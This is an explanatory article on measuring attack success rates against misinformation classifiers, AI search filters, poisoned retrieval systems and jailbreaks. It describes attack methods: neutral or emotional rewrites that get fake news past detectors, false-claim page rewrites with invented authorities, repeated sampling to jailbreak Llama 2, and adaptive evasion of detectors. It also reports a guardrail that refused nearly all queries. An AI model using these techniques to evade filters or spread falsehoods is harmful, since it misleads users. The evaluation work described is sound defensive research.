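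The researchers then gave Llama positive, negative and neutral versions of every article and counted the changes in its answers. The percentages and pooled rates below are calculated from those counts.

| Dataset and rewrite | Real-to-fake | Fake-to-real | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact, positive | 12 of 44 (27%) | 4 of 22 (18%) | 16 of 66 (24%) |
| PolitiFact, negative | 13 of 45 (29%) | 2 of 22 (9%) | 15 of 67 (22%) |
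| PolitiFact, neutral | 5 of 45 (11%) | 10 of 22 (45%) | 15 of 67 (22%) |
| GossipCop, positive | 260 of 633 (41%) | 26 of 267 (10%) | 286 of 900 (32%) |
| GossipCop, negative | 299 of 633 (47%) | 34 of 267 (13%) | 333 of 900 (37%) |
| GossipCop, neutral | 81 of 633 (13%) | 128 of 267 (48%) | 209 of 900 (23%) |

On PolitiFact, the negative and neutral rewrites have identical pooled ASRs, but the neutral one got five times as many fake articles past Llama. On GossipCop, the neutral rewrite has the lowest pooled ASR of the three but by far the highest fake-to-real rate, so ranking the attacks by pooled ASR would make the one most useful to someone spreading fake news look the least dangerous.

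Llama was more likely to call an article real when its wording was neutral, and fake when it was emotional in either direction. Tahmasebi and colleagues suggest that this is because news agencies try to report neutrally while fake news often plays on emotions. Llama's accuracy on GossipCop, also calculated from the counts, shows the same pattern:

| GossipCop version | False accuracy | Factual accuracy |
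|---|---|---|
| Original | 33.7% | 79.9% |
| Positive | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Negative | 63.8% | 45.6% |
| Neutral | 25.4% | 79.5% |

The negative rewrite made Llama catch nearly twice as many fake articles, but Llama then also flagged more than half of the real ones. So the drop in Llama's F1 in the first GossipCop test probably came entirely from extra false alarms. The counts suggest that making the fake articles positive in that test made them easier for Llama to catch.

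Llama correctly flagged 267 of the 792 fake articles before the neutral rewrite. Afterward, it missed 48% of those 267 but flagged 62 that it had previously missed, so its accuracy on fake articles fell by only eight percentage points.

### Does neutral wording always look real?

Tahmasebi and colleagues describe the preference for neutral wording as a general bias in leading detectors. Their results support this for Llama, but SheepDog behaved differently. On PolitiFact, neutral rewriting made SheepDog flag more articles of both kinds, raising its accuracy on false articles from 87.77% to 97.77% and lowering its accuracy on factual ones from 91.33% to 68.88%.

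On the neutral GossipCop articles, SheepDog caught 96.46% of the fake ones but left only 7.26% of the real ones unflagged. Its ASR over all false items was 3.5%, but it behaved much like detector C, which flags everything. AdSent, the detector that Tahmasebi and colleagues trained on neutral rewrites, had a higher ASR of 27.7% on the same articles, but it was a much better detector because it left 88.56% of the real ones unflagged.

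Some flips from real to fake may also be correct. An expert compared 30 PolitiFact rewrites with their originals, ten for each tone. All ten neutral rewrites preserved the facts, but three of the negative ones did not, mostly because the language model had altered quotations. Ten articles are too few to correct the real-to-fake rate for negative rewrites, but that rate is probably somewhat inflated. The high fake-to-real rate for neutral rewrites looks more reliable.

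### Which rate to use

The fake-to-real rate is the relevant ASR for measuring whether a classifier still flags false content. The corresponding accuracy measure is the classifier's accuracy on false content under attack.

A pooled attack success rate doesn't show which kind of error became less common when the rate improves. *MANTIS* (2026), a study of detectors facing changes in style, emotion and framing, counts an article as a failure if any of three rewrites overturns a correct classification. On GossipCop, this rate was 8.61% for SheepDog and 5.06% for the study's own detector. The new detector could be passing fewer fake articles as true, flagging fewer real ones as fake, or both. The two directions also involve different attacks, because the rewrites make fake articles more sober and real ones more sensational.

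The real-to-fake rate matters when someone wants to suppress a true report. A company that has polluted a river, for instance, might want a platform to flag the newspaper article about it. The corresponding measure is factual accuracy under attack, and a classifier can do badly on it despite an excellent fake-to-real rate.

The importance of a real-to-fake rate depends on what the attacker can change. The company can't rewrite the newspaper's article, but it can post comments underneath. Le and colleagues point out this advantage of comment attacks. GenFEND's real-to-fake rates of 36% to 55% therefore measure a plausible form of sabotage. Llama's 47% rate on negative rewrites is more of a concern for honest writers, who may trigger a false alarm just by reporting a true story in emotional language.

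## Filters for AI search: low attack success through overblocking

An AI search engine finds several web pages on a question and has a language model write one answer from them. A false claim on one page can end up in the answer, so developers add filters that remove suspect passages before the model reads them, or that check the answer before the user sees it. *Counter-GEO-Bench* (Zheng, Zhao and Yang, 2026) tested four such filters. The lowest attack success rate (ASR) was 0.4%, for a system that refused almost every question whether or not anyone had attacked it.

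The "GEO" in the name stands for generative engine optimization, which means rewriting a web page so that AI search engines are more likely to use it. Honest publishers do this with clearer headings and quotable statistics, but attackers can use the same techniques to spread a false claim.

### Two rewrites of the same page

The benchmark has 247 queries, each with five web pages from Google's top results. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, rewrote one page per query twice. The first rewrite improves the structure and phrasing but keeps the facts. The second optimizes the page just as strongly but inserts a false claim. Three open language models, Gemma-4, Qwen-3.5 and Llama-4, then answered each query from the most relevant passages of the five pages.

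The fact-preserving rewrite catches filters that react to style. Suppose a filter blocks every page with tidy headings and confident citations. In a test with only original and attacked pages, it would look excellent, because it would block the attacks and let the plain originals through. Adding the fact-preserving rewrites would show that it blocks accurate pages in that style as often as false ones.

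The two rewrites also differ in ways other than truth. The instructions for the false version required the claim to appear in at least three places and called for invented experts, studies and reviews. The instructions for the other version prohibited all of this. A filter could therefore do well by detecting repetition or fake authority, without any sign that the claim is false. A third rewrite that pushed a true claim just as hard would show whether the filter responds to these techniques or to falsehood.

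Researchers disagree about which optimized pages count as attacks. Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, treat the fact-preserving rewrite as the attack, which succeeds if the answer uses the page as a source. Their average ASR without a defence was 50.3%, close to the 55.7% that Zheng and colleagues report, but the two figures count different events. A filter that blocked every optimized page would have an ASR of 0% in Li and Shao's study but a very high false alarm rate in Zheng's.

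Zheng and colleagues counted only rewrites that passed a quality gate, which scored their length, predictability, naturalness and similarity to the original. They started with 1,000 queries. About 60% of the fact-preserving rewrites passed, but only 27% of the false ones did, and 250 queries had a passing rewrite of each kind. A manual check removed three of these, leaving 247. The gate probably raises the ASR a little. In a later test with another rewriting model, the ASR was 55.7% for all 247 rewrites and 59.3% for the 54 that would have passed.

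### A mean of full and partial successes

The language model Claude Opus 4.6 scored each answer to an attacked query as 1 if it asserted the false claim without hedging, 0.5 if it hedged the claim or stated it alongside the truth, and 0 if it was correct. The ASR is the mean of these scores, so an ASR of 50% could mean that half the answers asserted the false claim or that every answer hedged it.

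Without a filter, the mean was 55.7%. The appendix gives the split for all 741 answers (247 queries on three models):

| Filter | Asserted | Hedged | Neither | Graded ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 239 | 347 | 155 | 55.7% |
| Granite Guardian | 257 | 287 | 197 | 54.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 216 | 346 | 179 | 52.5% |
| C-GEO Guard | 111 | 210 | 420 | 29.2% |

Without a filter, only 32% of the attacks fully succeeded, while 79% had at least some effect. Reading 55.7% as the share of users told a falsehood outright would overstate that share by more than 20 points.

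The mean can also improve while the worst outcome becomes more common. With Granite Guardian, the graded ASR fell by 1.7 points, but the number of answers that asserted the false claim rose from 239 to 257. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse an unhedged falsehood is than a hedged one. The scoring rule counts it as twice as bad by convention.

The 95% confidence interval for the 55.7% runs from 53.1% to 58.2%, which is probably too narrow. Its width is about what 741 independent answers would give, but the three models answered the same 247 queries and agreed far more often than they would by chance.

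### False alarms per passage

IBM's Granite Guardian and Meta's Llama Guard 3 are general safety filters, which here removed passages they classified as harmful or unsafe. C-GEO Guard, the researchers' own filter, compares each passage with typical examples of eight kinds of false rewrite, such as fake citations, and blocks the passage if the similarity reaches 0.90.

Along with the ASR, Zheng and colleagues report the false positive rate (FPR), or false alarm rate, which for these three filters is the share of harmless passages blocked. The quality scores in the table are for answers to attacked queries, on a scale from 1 to 5.

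| Filter | Blocked: original pages | Blocked: fact-preserving rewrite | Blocked: false rewrite | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 4.49 |
| Granite Guardian | 0.43% | 0.29% | 0.61% | 4.37 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.65% | 0.47% | 0.83% | 4.38 |
| C-GEO Guard | 2.30% | 2.16% | 10.27% | 4.48 |

The two safety filters have low false positive rates because they block almost nothing. They screen for problems such as toxic or dangerous content, which a calm paragraph with a wrong fact does not contain. Granite Guardian's 1.7-point reduction in ASR was not statistically significant (interval −0.7 to 4.0). Llama Guard's 3.2-point reduction was significant but of little practical use.

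C-GEO Guard cut the ASR by 26.5 points and blocked about 2% of harmless passages. Each query comes with about 11 passages, so up to a quarter of ordinary queries would lose a harmless passage. The models' accuracy on unattacked queries hardly changed (up 0.2 points on average), presumably because the remaining passages contained the same information. Blocking would matter more to the publishers of the blocked pages.

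The 2% also depends on the threshold. On passages set aside for calibration, the filter caught 65% of the false ones and blocked 2.6% of the clean ones at a threshold of 0.90. At 0.84, it caught 90% of the false passages but blocked 10.7% of the clean ones, or more than one clean passage per query.

One remedy is to compare filters at the same false positive rate. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), a study of defences against planted passages, reports each defence's miss rate and false positive rate at its own setting, and its miss rate when all are set to a 5% false positive rate. *Counter-GEO-Bench* has no such comparison, and some of C-GEO Guard's lead comes from blocking more. Setting the other two filters to block more would probably not help them much, since they block passages in the false condition only slightly more often than in the clean one.

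### A filter trained on the same kind of attack

C-GEO Guard had a large advantage over the others because Zheng and colleagues trained it on 293 false rewrites that came from the same model, under the same instructions, as those in the test. The training and test queries were different.

Two further tests, both with Qwen-3.5 writing the answers, show how much this matters.

| False rewrites | ASR without filter | ASR with C-GEO Guard | Relative reduction |
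|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, original instructions | 55.9% | 29.4% | 47% |
| GPT 5.5, same optimization instructions | 55.7% | 22.1% | 60% |
| GPT 5.5, independently written instructions | 50.6% | 34.4% | 32% |

The filter did better when only the rewriting model changed, although accuracy with the fact-preserving rewrites fell by 4.2 points. New instructions, which no longer required the false claim to appear three times, cut the benefit to 32%. That figure is the best guide to how the filter would handle an unfamiliar attacker, but it may be optimistic because nobody in these tests was trying to evade the filter.

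### More changes than the filter could have made

With Llama-4, Granite Guardian appeared to help the attacker. The ASR rose from 54.7% to 56.9%, and the number of answers that asserted the false claim rose from 89 to 120. Zheng and colleagues count 74 queries with a worse result and 57 with a better one. They suggest that the filter removed clean passages that contradicted the false claim, which left nothing to make the model hedge.

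This could explain some of the changes, but not most of them. Granite Guardian blocked 0.61% of about 2,780 passages, or roughly 17, so the filter altered what the model read for at most about 17 queries. But 131 scores changed, so the rest must have changed for some other reason, perhaps because the model or the judge gave different outputs on a second run. The split of 74 to 57 could also easily be due to chance.

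This casts some doubt on the small reductions too. The significance test accounts for chance in the choice of queries, but not for a general shift in results between testing sessions. A second run without any filter would show how large such shifts are. Other researchers could try this, since *Counter-GEO-Bench EMNLP Shared Materials* includes the test code and 237 of the 247 false rewrites.

### How refusals produced an ASR of 0.4%

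The fourth filter checks answers instead of passages. It is part of NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's software for adding safety checks to language models. After writing an answer, the model checks whether the retrieved passages support it, and the system replaces an unsupported answer with a refusal.

According to NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking*, the check relies only on the retrieved evidence. It can catch claims the model made up, but it will probably let through a false claim repeated from a retrieved page, because the page supports it. There was therefore little reason to expect this filter to detect the attacks.

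With Llama-4, its ASR was nevertheless 0.4%, compared with 54.7% without a filter. The system refused 98.8% of the attacked answers, but also 98.4% of the clean ones. Its accuracy on clean queries fell from 82.4% to 1.8%. The system behaved much like the hypothetical detector that flags everything, though it was real software and wasn't designed to do so.

The attack success rate is low because refusals were scored 0, the score meant for correct answers. The appendix lists 246 of the 247 attacked answers as 0, and about 244 of those were refusals. Only three answers got through, and one of them asserted the false claim in full, compared with 36% for Llama-4 without a filter. Three answers are far too few for a reliable rate, but they provide no evidence that the check recognised anything.

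A simple formula shows what to expect from a system that refuses at random. If refusals have nothing to do with the attack and each scores 0, then:

- expected ASR = (1 − share of attacked answers refused) × ASR without the filter

| Model with NeMo self-check | Clean answers refused | Attacked answers refused | ASR without filter | Expected from random refusals | Measured ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
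| Llama-4 | 98.4% | 98.8% | 54.7% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Gemma-4 | 6.4% | 6.8% | 56.5% | 52.7% | 50.2% |
| Qwen-3.5 | 4.9% | 3.2% | 55.9% | 54.1% | 52.0% |

Random refusals would have worked about as well for Llama-4. For the other two models, the measured ASR is about two points lower than expected, but the check may not be the cause. With Qwen, the check refused eight attacked answers, while the number of answers scored 0 rose by 18. The check can't change an answer it lets through, so at least ten of those improvements had another cause.

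With Qwen, the system also refused more clean answers (12) than attacked ones (8). A difference of four answers is too small to support Zheng and colleagues' description of the check as "anticorrelated with the attack", but there is no sign that the check can tell attacked answers from clean ones.

Zheng and colleagues were right to leave Llama-4 out of NeMo's average. The average over Gemma and Qwen is 51.1%. Including Llama-4 would have lowered it to 34.2% and made NeMo look nearly as good as C-GEO Guard. In a benchmark that reported only ASR, there would have been no reason to exclude Llama-4.

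The near-total refusal is probably due more to one combination of model and prompt than to the software. Zheng and colleagues attribute it to an incompatibility between Llama-4 and the prompt's format. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the check depends strongly on how well the model follows the prompt, and the system blocks the answer if the model runs out of tokens before giving a verdict. NVIDIA's *LLM Self-Check* also advises developers to treat the example prompts only as a starting point. Testing the system on a few dozen ordinary questions would have revealed the problem before any attack.

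### Refusals and caution in other systems

The same thing happened in a system that answers questions about British building rules. The master's thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested defences, alone and in combination, against false passages planted in the system's documents. One defence filtered the retrieved passages, and another checked the finished answer against its sources, much as NeMo does.

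| Defence | ASR | Attacked questions refused | Attacked questions answered correctly | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Passage filter | 2.3% | 0% | 85.7% | 92.3% |
| Answer check | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Both | 0.0% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 32.1% |

The combination had the lowest ASR of the defences, but it correctly answered fewer than half as many attacked questions as the system with no defence. For the answer check alone, the formula for random refusals predicts an ASR of 4.4%, close to the measured 4.6%.

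The passage filter did much better, with an ASR of 2.3% and no refusals. It demotes any document that isn't on an approved list, regardless of whether its content is true. This suits a fixed collection of official rules but not AI search, because no one can draw up such a list for the whole web.

A defence can also lower the ASR without refusing anything, by making the model use fewer sources. Li and colleagues added a warning about manipulated sources to the prompt of GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model. The ASR fell from 45.5% to 36.4%, and the use of harmless sources, measured against an answer from clean pages, fell from 89.7% to 71.7%. Both are relative drops of 20%. On these figures, the warning made the model use all its sources less but did not help it identify the manipulated ones.

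### Do people agree with the judge?

An ASR for written answers depends on what the judge counts as a success. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) tested TrustRAG, a defence against planted passages, on 100 questions with one planted passage each, and scored the same answers in two ways. The attacker's false answer appeared in 60 answers both with and without the defence, so TrustRAG seemed useless. But when a language model judged whether each answer endorsed the falsehood, it found 35 that did without the defence and 11 with it.

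Some of the defended answers mentioned the false answer only to question it. Dahal and Xiong read all 20 cases in which the false answer appeared only after they switched the defence on, and found that only six endorsed it. The scale in *Counter-GEO-Bench* should avoid most of this problem because it distinguishes claims that an answer asserts from those it hedges or rejects.

To check the judge, Zheng and colleagues had two people score 150 answers, 50 from each model, with about equal numbers at each of the judge's three levels. The two annotators gave the same score to 123 answers, or 82%. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa:

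- kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The two annotators would agree 34% of the time by chance, given how often each used each score. Kappa is therefore (0.82 − 0.34) ÷ (1 − 0.34), or about 0.73. The judge agreed with one annotator on 124 answers (kappa 0.74) and with the other on 137 (kappa 0.87), so it matched each annotator at least as well as they matched each other. No disagreement was larger than one step on the scale.

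This level of agreement is good enough to trust a reduction of 26.5 points, but less reassuring for the small reductions. The graded ASR on these 150 answers was 47.7% according to the judge, and 48.7% and 50.3% according to the annotators. These gaps of 1.0 and 2.6 points are about as large as the reductions for Granite Guardian and Llama Guard. They would cancel out in a comparison if the judge made the same errors with and without a filter, but the annotators saw only answers from the unfiltered systems. Agreement was also lowest for Llama-4, the model with which Granite Guardian seemed to help the attacker.

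## Repeated attempts, judges and sample size: when two rates can be compared

An attack with an attack success rate (ASR) of 65% looks better than one with 40%, just as a treatment with a 65% survival rate looks better than one with 40%. But nobody would accept the medical comparison if the researchers had counted survival after two years for one group and three years for the other, however many patients took part. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use this analogy to argue that many comparisons of ASRs are unsound. They set two conditions for a meaningful comparison:

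- Conceptual coherence: the two rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare.
- Measurement validity: each rate measures its own quantity accurately.

Their examples are chatbots that attackers try to talk into giving harmful answers, but most of the reasoning also applies to misinformation classifiers.

To say what an ASR estimates, an evaluator has to specify what counts as success and what the attacker's goals, knowledge and resources are. For a misinformation classifier, the goal might be to get false health claims in Hindi past a platform's filter. An attack might succeed if the filter passes a version that still makes the same claim, and the attacker might have 50 tries and see only whether the platform accepts each one. An ASR of 30% under these rules can't be compared with an ASR of 30% for English political headlines when the attacker can rewrite each headline only once.

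Giving both systems the same test doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues mention a system whose developers trained a new version on the test items, which makes that version's score meaningless. A fair comparison also doesn't always require identical tests. Comparing a classifier's robustness in English and French requires different items for each language, but the same definition of success.

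Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the literature and found that definitions of ASR were often ambiguous and that published code often left out the calculation. Readers usually can't correct an unfair comparison unless the researchers recorded every attempt in detail.

### One try or any of twenty

The name "attack success rate" is slightly misleading, because the figure usually gives the share of goals achieved, not the share of attempts that worked. If an attacker tries 20 rewrites of a false claim and only the last gets past the classifier, 5% of the rewrites worked, but the attacker achieved the goal.

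If every try has the same chance p of success and the tries are independent, all K tries fail with probability (1 − p)^K. Therefore:

- chance that at least one of K tries succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt on a claim independently has a 5% chance of fooling the classifier, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The same classifier therefore has an attack success rate (ASR) of 5% in a test that allows one attempt per claim and 64% in a test that allows 20.

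Real rewrites are not independent, so the formula is only a rough guide. Each row of this table describes a classifier with an ASR of 5% on one try.

| How the successes are spread | ASR on one try | ASR on any of 20 tries |
|---|---|---|
| One claim in 20 always gets through, and the others never do | 5% | 5% |
| Half the claims have a 10% chance on each try, and the others have none | 5% | 44% |
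| Every claim has a 5% chance on each try | 5% | 64% |
| Every claim has exactly one rewrite among its 20 that gets through | 5% | 100% |

The first row applies to an attacker who submits identical text 20 times to a deterministic classifier, which always gives the same output for the same input. Repetition doesn't help this attacker, but it can help against a language model whose output is partly random, because the verdict on the same claim may change between attempts.

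An attacker who deliberately varies the rewrites or learns from each failure can succeed more often than one who makes independent tries. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026) describes a three-round attack on a fact-checking system in which the detector's responses and the checks on each rewrite guide the next attempt. The chance of success in the third round therefore depends on the first two, so an evaluator has to measure the ASR for several tries instead of calculating it from the ASR for one.

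Evaluators can also combine the results of several attacks in different ways. If two rewriting styles each get 30% of false claims past a classifier, an evaluator who reports the better single style gets an ASR of 30%. An evaluator who counts a success whenever either style works on a claim gets an ASR between 30% and 60%, depending on how much the two sets of claims overlap. Chouldechova and colleagues found chatbot studies that use the name "Top-1" for both calculations.

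### Why 0.89 may not beat 0.31

One of the comparisons that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise comes from a 2023 study in which Huang and colleagues tested two attacks on a 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. One attack varied the settings that control how the model chooses its words and had an ASR of 0.89. The other added a specially constructed string of characters to each harmful request and had an ASR of 0.31.

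For the first attack, Huang and colleagues generated 392 outputs per request, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model chose the most promising one for the judge. For the second attack, they generated one output per request. The first attack's rate of 0.89 is therefore roughly how often at least one of 392 outputs succeeds, while the second attack's rate of 0.31 is how often a single output succeeds.

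Even if each output had only a 1% chance of success, 392 independent outputs would include at least one success 98% of the time. The 58-point gap therefore doesn't show which attack is more effective, even though it is far too large to be due to chance. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test: since the second attack builds its string in 500 steps, an evaluator could try the strings from 392 of those steps and count a success if any of them works.

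They also ran an experiment with 100 harmful requests, generating 49 outputs per request under each setting. The ASR for a single output stayed at about 20% under nearly all settings. But the share of requests for which at least one of the 49 outputs succeeded rose as the settings made the model's output more random.

The table above helps explain this. With little randomness, a request nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, so repeating it adds little. More randomness gives many requests that had almost no chance of success a small chance. A request with a 2% chance of success per output has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 49 outputs.

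Repeating a request without altering it can be a strong attack. Chouldechova and colleagues submitted 160 unaltered requests to a smaller version of Llama 2, generated 50 outputs for each with high randomness, and measured an ASR of 83%, counting a request as a success if any output worked. An earlier study by Chu and colleagues used the same rule with about 50 attempts per request, and the best of its 17 specially designed attacks on this model had an ASR of 88%. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point difference isn't exact. But most of the other 16 attacks were below 60%, and unaltered requests with one output each had an ASR of 31%. Much of the apparent power of these attacks may therefore come from the number of attempts.

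Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that any new attack with many attempts be required to beat simple repetition. For a deterministic misinformation classifier, the equivalent would be a set of ordinary paraphrases written without feedback. An attack that gets ten tries per claim, like the one Bethany and colleagues used on Perplexity, should beat ten such paraphrases.

### A limit of 50 queries

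Some attacks on misinformation classifiers need several thousand queries to alter one text, and a platform would probably block an account that sent that many. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion therefore allowed only 50 queries per text when they tested TREPAT, an attack they presented at the language processing conference EMNLP in November 2025. TREPAT applies a language model's rewrites to a text either whole or in small steps.

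The table gives the share of BERT's decisions that each attack changed within 50 queries. The texts are the ones in the BODEGA benchmark.

| Task | Average length | BERT-ATTACK | BeamAttack | TREPAT, whole rewrites | TREPAT, small steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 24 words | 35% | 24% | 56% | 39% |
| Fact checking | 41 words | 31% | 10% | 64% | 44% |
| Rumours | 320 words | 5% | 4% | 17% | 14% |
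| Hyperpartisan news | 709 words | 0% | 0% | 30% | 18.5% |

Without a query limit, BERT-ATTACK succeeded on about 70% of the propaganda sentences against BERT, twice its rate with the limit.

BERT-ATTACK scored 0% on news because it starts by removing each word in turn to find out which ones most affect the classifier's output. This takes about 700 queries for an average article, so the attack reaches the query limit before it replaces any words. When Przybyła and colleagues made it choose the words at random instead, its success rate on news rose to 11%. A platform that had tested only the original version might have concluded that its news classifier was immune to word swaps.

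The same query limit doesn't make the four tasks comparable, because 50 queries are plenty for a short sentence and very few for a long article. The ranking of the attacks also depends on the limit. By BODEGA score, which also measures similarity to the original text, both versions of TREPAT were ahead of the older attacks at limits between 10 and 100 queries, and BeamAttack's advantage appeared only at 250.

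Lowering the limit from 50 queries to 25 might reduce the attack success rate only slightly. Attacks that rewrote whole news articles used 38 queries on average, including the failures. If every failed attack used all 50, the successful ones averaged only about 11.

Platforms don't disclose how many posts they accept from a user, but Przybyła and colleagues cite estimates of between 10 and 100 a day. An attacker with several accounts or a few days could exceed 50. Someone who has attacked the same classifier before may also know which changes work and need few queries for the next text, but a limit per text doesn't count the queries made on earlier texts. Frequent updates to the classifier would make this experience less useful.

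As in the original BODEGA tests, the simulated attacker sees a score, such as "27% credible", that a platform would normally hide. Przybyła and colleagues kept the score so that platforms could test their own filters with TREPAT but attackers couldn't easily use TREPAT against them. The success rates are probably higher than they would be if the attacker saw only yes-or-no answers.

Przybyła and colleagues chose TREPAT's language model and prompts using a separate set of texts before running the main test. This avoids the slight bias that Aldahoul and Zaki introduced by reporting results from whichever of two prompts did better on the test items.

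### New attackers against a fixed detector

The 2024 shared task tested the specially trained RoBERTa on attacks that were not used in its training. A harder test would freeze the classifier and then let new attackers practise on it.

Tian and Rizoiu (2026) ran such a test in *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*. They used detectors of information operations, which are campaigns that use networks of accounts to influence the public. These detectors flag accounts by their behaviour, such as how often they retweet and how long they wait between posts. Because the detectors don't classify text as true or false, their miss rates can't be compared with the ASRs of misinformation classifiers, but the same kind of test would work for both.

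The attackers are simulated accounts that choose the emotion, type and timing of each post, while a language model writes the text. Tian and Rizoiu based them on campaigns that Twitter had removed. They trained attackers and detectors in turn, then used the resulting attackers to train new detectors. To test whether the new detectors would remain effective, they kept four detectors unchanged and trained new attackers against each for 100 rounds.

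Some of the new attackers began by imitating the removed campaigns, some had already learned to attract engagement, and some had already learned to evade another detector. Each cell of the table gives the miss rate against the original attackers, then against the new ones.

| What the detector trained on | Imitators | Engagement seekers | Experienced evaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed campaigns only | 41% → 78% | 28% → 52% | 46% → 81% |
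| Experienced evaders only | 33% → 64% | 24% → 41% | 19% → 31% |
| All kinds of attacker, in random order | 22% → 37% | 17% → 26% | 21% → 34% |
| All kinds of attacker, from easy to hard | 15% → 23% | 12% → 18% | 16% → 22% |

The new attackers raised the miss rate by 6 to 8 percentage points for the detector trained from easy to hard, by 9 to 15 for the one trained in random order, and by 24 to 37 for the one trained only on removed campaigns. The benefit of training can be narrow. The second detector was fairly robust to experienced evaders, the kind it had trained on, but missed 64% of the new imitators.

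These comparisons are fairer than most. Each attacker had the same number of training rounds, and the evaluation used the same kinds of account for every detector. Tian and Rizoiu kept the detectors unchanged while the attackers learned, so the detectors can't have improved their results by flagging more accounts during that time. In an earlier test, the false alarm rate was 10% for the detector trained from easy to hard and 11% for the one trained in random order.

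Those two detectors differ more convincingly in their final miss rates than in how much the rates rose. Results varied across five runs, with standard deviations of 2 to 5 points. Against engagement seekers, the rises of 6 and 9 points are too close to rank, but the final rates of 18% and 26% are probably far enough apart.

A miss rate after 100 rounds also isn't an upper limit, since the attackers might improve with more practice. On a separate validation set that Tian and Rizoiu tracked during training, the new attackers pushed the random-order detector's miss rate above 50% from two of the three starting points, although the final rates on the test accounts were 37% and 34%. The gap may come from differences between the two sets or from a temporary peak. The miss rate of the detector trained from easy to hard stayed below 50% throughout.

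### Harmless requests and mislabelled claims

Even when two rates estimate comparable quantities, the test items may be unsuitable. Chu and colleagues used 160 supposedly harmful requests, and 31% to 52% of them succeeded without any attack, depending on the chatbot. But one was for tips on using adult dating apps, and answering it would hardly break a reasonable rule. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests about political activities and found only one where complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were harmless.

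Mislabelled items cause a similar problem for misinformation classifiers. If 10% of the claims labelled false in a test set are actually true, a classifier that correctly leaves them unflagged will have an ASR of at least 10% over all items labelled false. A worse classifier that flags them will have those mistakes counted as correct.

Two rates are also hard to compare if the items differ in difficulty. Chouldechova and colleagues object to comparing a chatbot's ASR on crime with its ASR on adult content, because one set of requests may be harder to refuse than the other. Similarly, a higher ASR on health claims than on climate claims may mean that the classifier is weaker on health or that the health claims in the test set are more obscure. Random samples of the false claims that users post about each topic on a platform would support a comparison, at least of the classifier's performance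 on that platform.

### When the judge makes mistakes

A judge can count a failed attack as a success or overlook a real one. Let a be the true success rate, meaning the share of attacks that would count as successful under a perfect judge. TPR, the judge's true positive rate, is the share of real successes that it recognises. FPR, its false positive rate, is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. ("Positive" here means that the judge counts the attack as a success, not that the classifier flags an item.)

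The judge correctly counts a share TPR of the real successes, which contributes TPR × a to the measured rate. It also counts a share FPR of the failures, which contributes FPR × (1 − a). On average, then:

- expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true success rate of 0.5. The judge is right 80% of the time for each, yet the expected ASRs are 0.46 and 0.60. The figures imply these error rates:

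| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The judge is more likely to label an attack on system B a success, whether or not it succeeded. The judge's overall accuracy doesn't show this, so readers can't correct the ASR if a paper reports only accuracy.

If the judge's TPR and FPR are the same for both systems, the comparison is safer because the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by (TPR − FPR). With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, a true gap of 10 points would appear as six, but the better system would still look better.

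Changing the judge can reverse which model appears more robust. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 test by Andriushchenko and colleagues of an attack on two Anthropic models. With a rule-based judge, the attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

A classifier that outputs "true" or "false" doesn't need a language model to read its verdict, but someone still has to decide whether a rewritten claim is false. If an evaluation counts every changed verdict as a success, its false positive rate depends on the attack. That rate would be 100% for TextTrojaners and about 1% for SINAI, based on figures from the 2024 shared task, where people checked whether rewrites kept the original meaning.

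False positives matter most when the true success rate is low. If a classifier's true ASR is 1% and the judge has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%, the expected measured ASR is 5.9%, and most of the recorded successes would be false positives. At such low rates, it makes sense for a person to check every recorded success, as there will be few of them.

Repeated attempts amplify the effect of a judge's errors. Suppose an attacker makes 20 attempts per claim and all of them fail. A judge that wrongly counts 2% of failures as successes would still record at least one success for 33% of the claims, if its errors were independent. An attack that searches until the judge records a success may find these errors even more often.

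An evaluator who knows both error rates can rearrange the formula to estimate the true success rate:

- a = (measured ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

This gives 0.5 for both systems A and B. But the error rates are estimates too. If people check 50 answers from one system and find 25 failed attacks, an FPR of 10% among those 25 has a margin of about 12 points either way, so the correction could add more error than it removes. Dividing by (TPR − FPR), which is 0.6 in the example, also widens a 5-point margin in the measured ASR to about 8 points.

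### How much chance could explain

An ASR from a test set also varies by chance, because another sample of items would give a slightly different result. For n independent items, an approximate 95% margin is:

- margin = 1.96 × √(ASR × (1 − ASR) ÷ n)

| ASR | Items | Approximate margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 5,000 | ±0.4 points |
| 50% | 400 | ±5 points |
| 50% | 122 | ±9 points |

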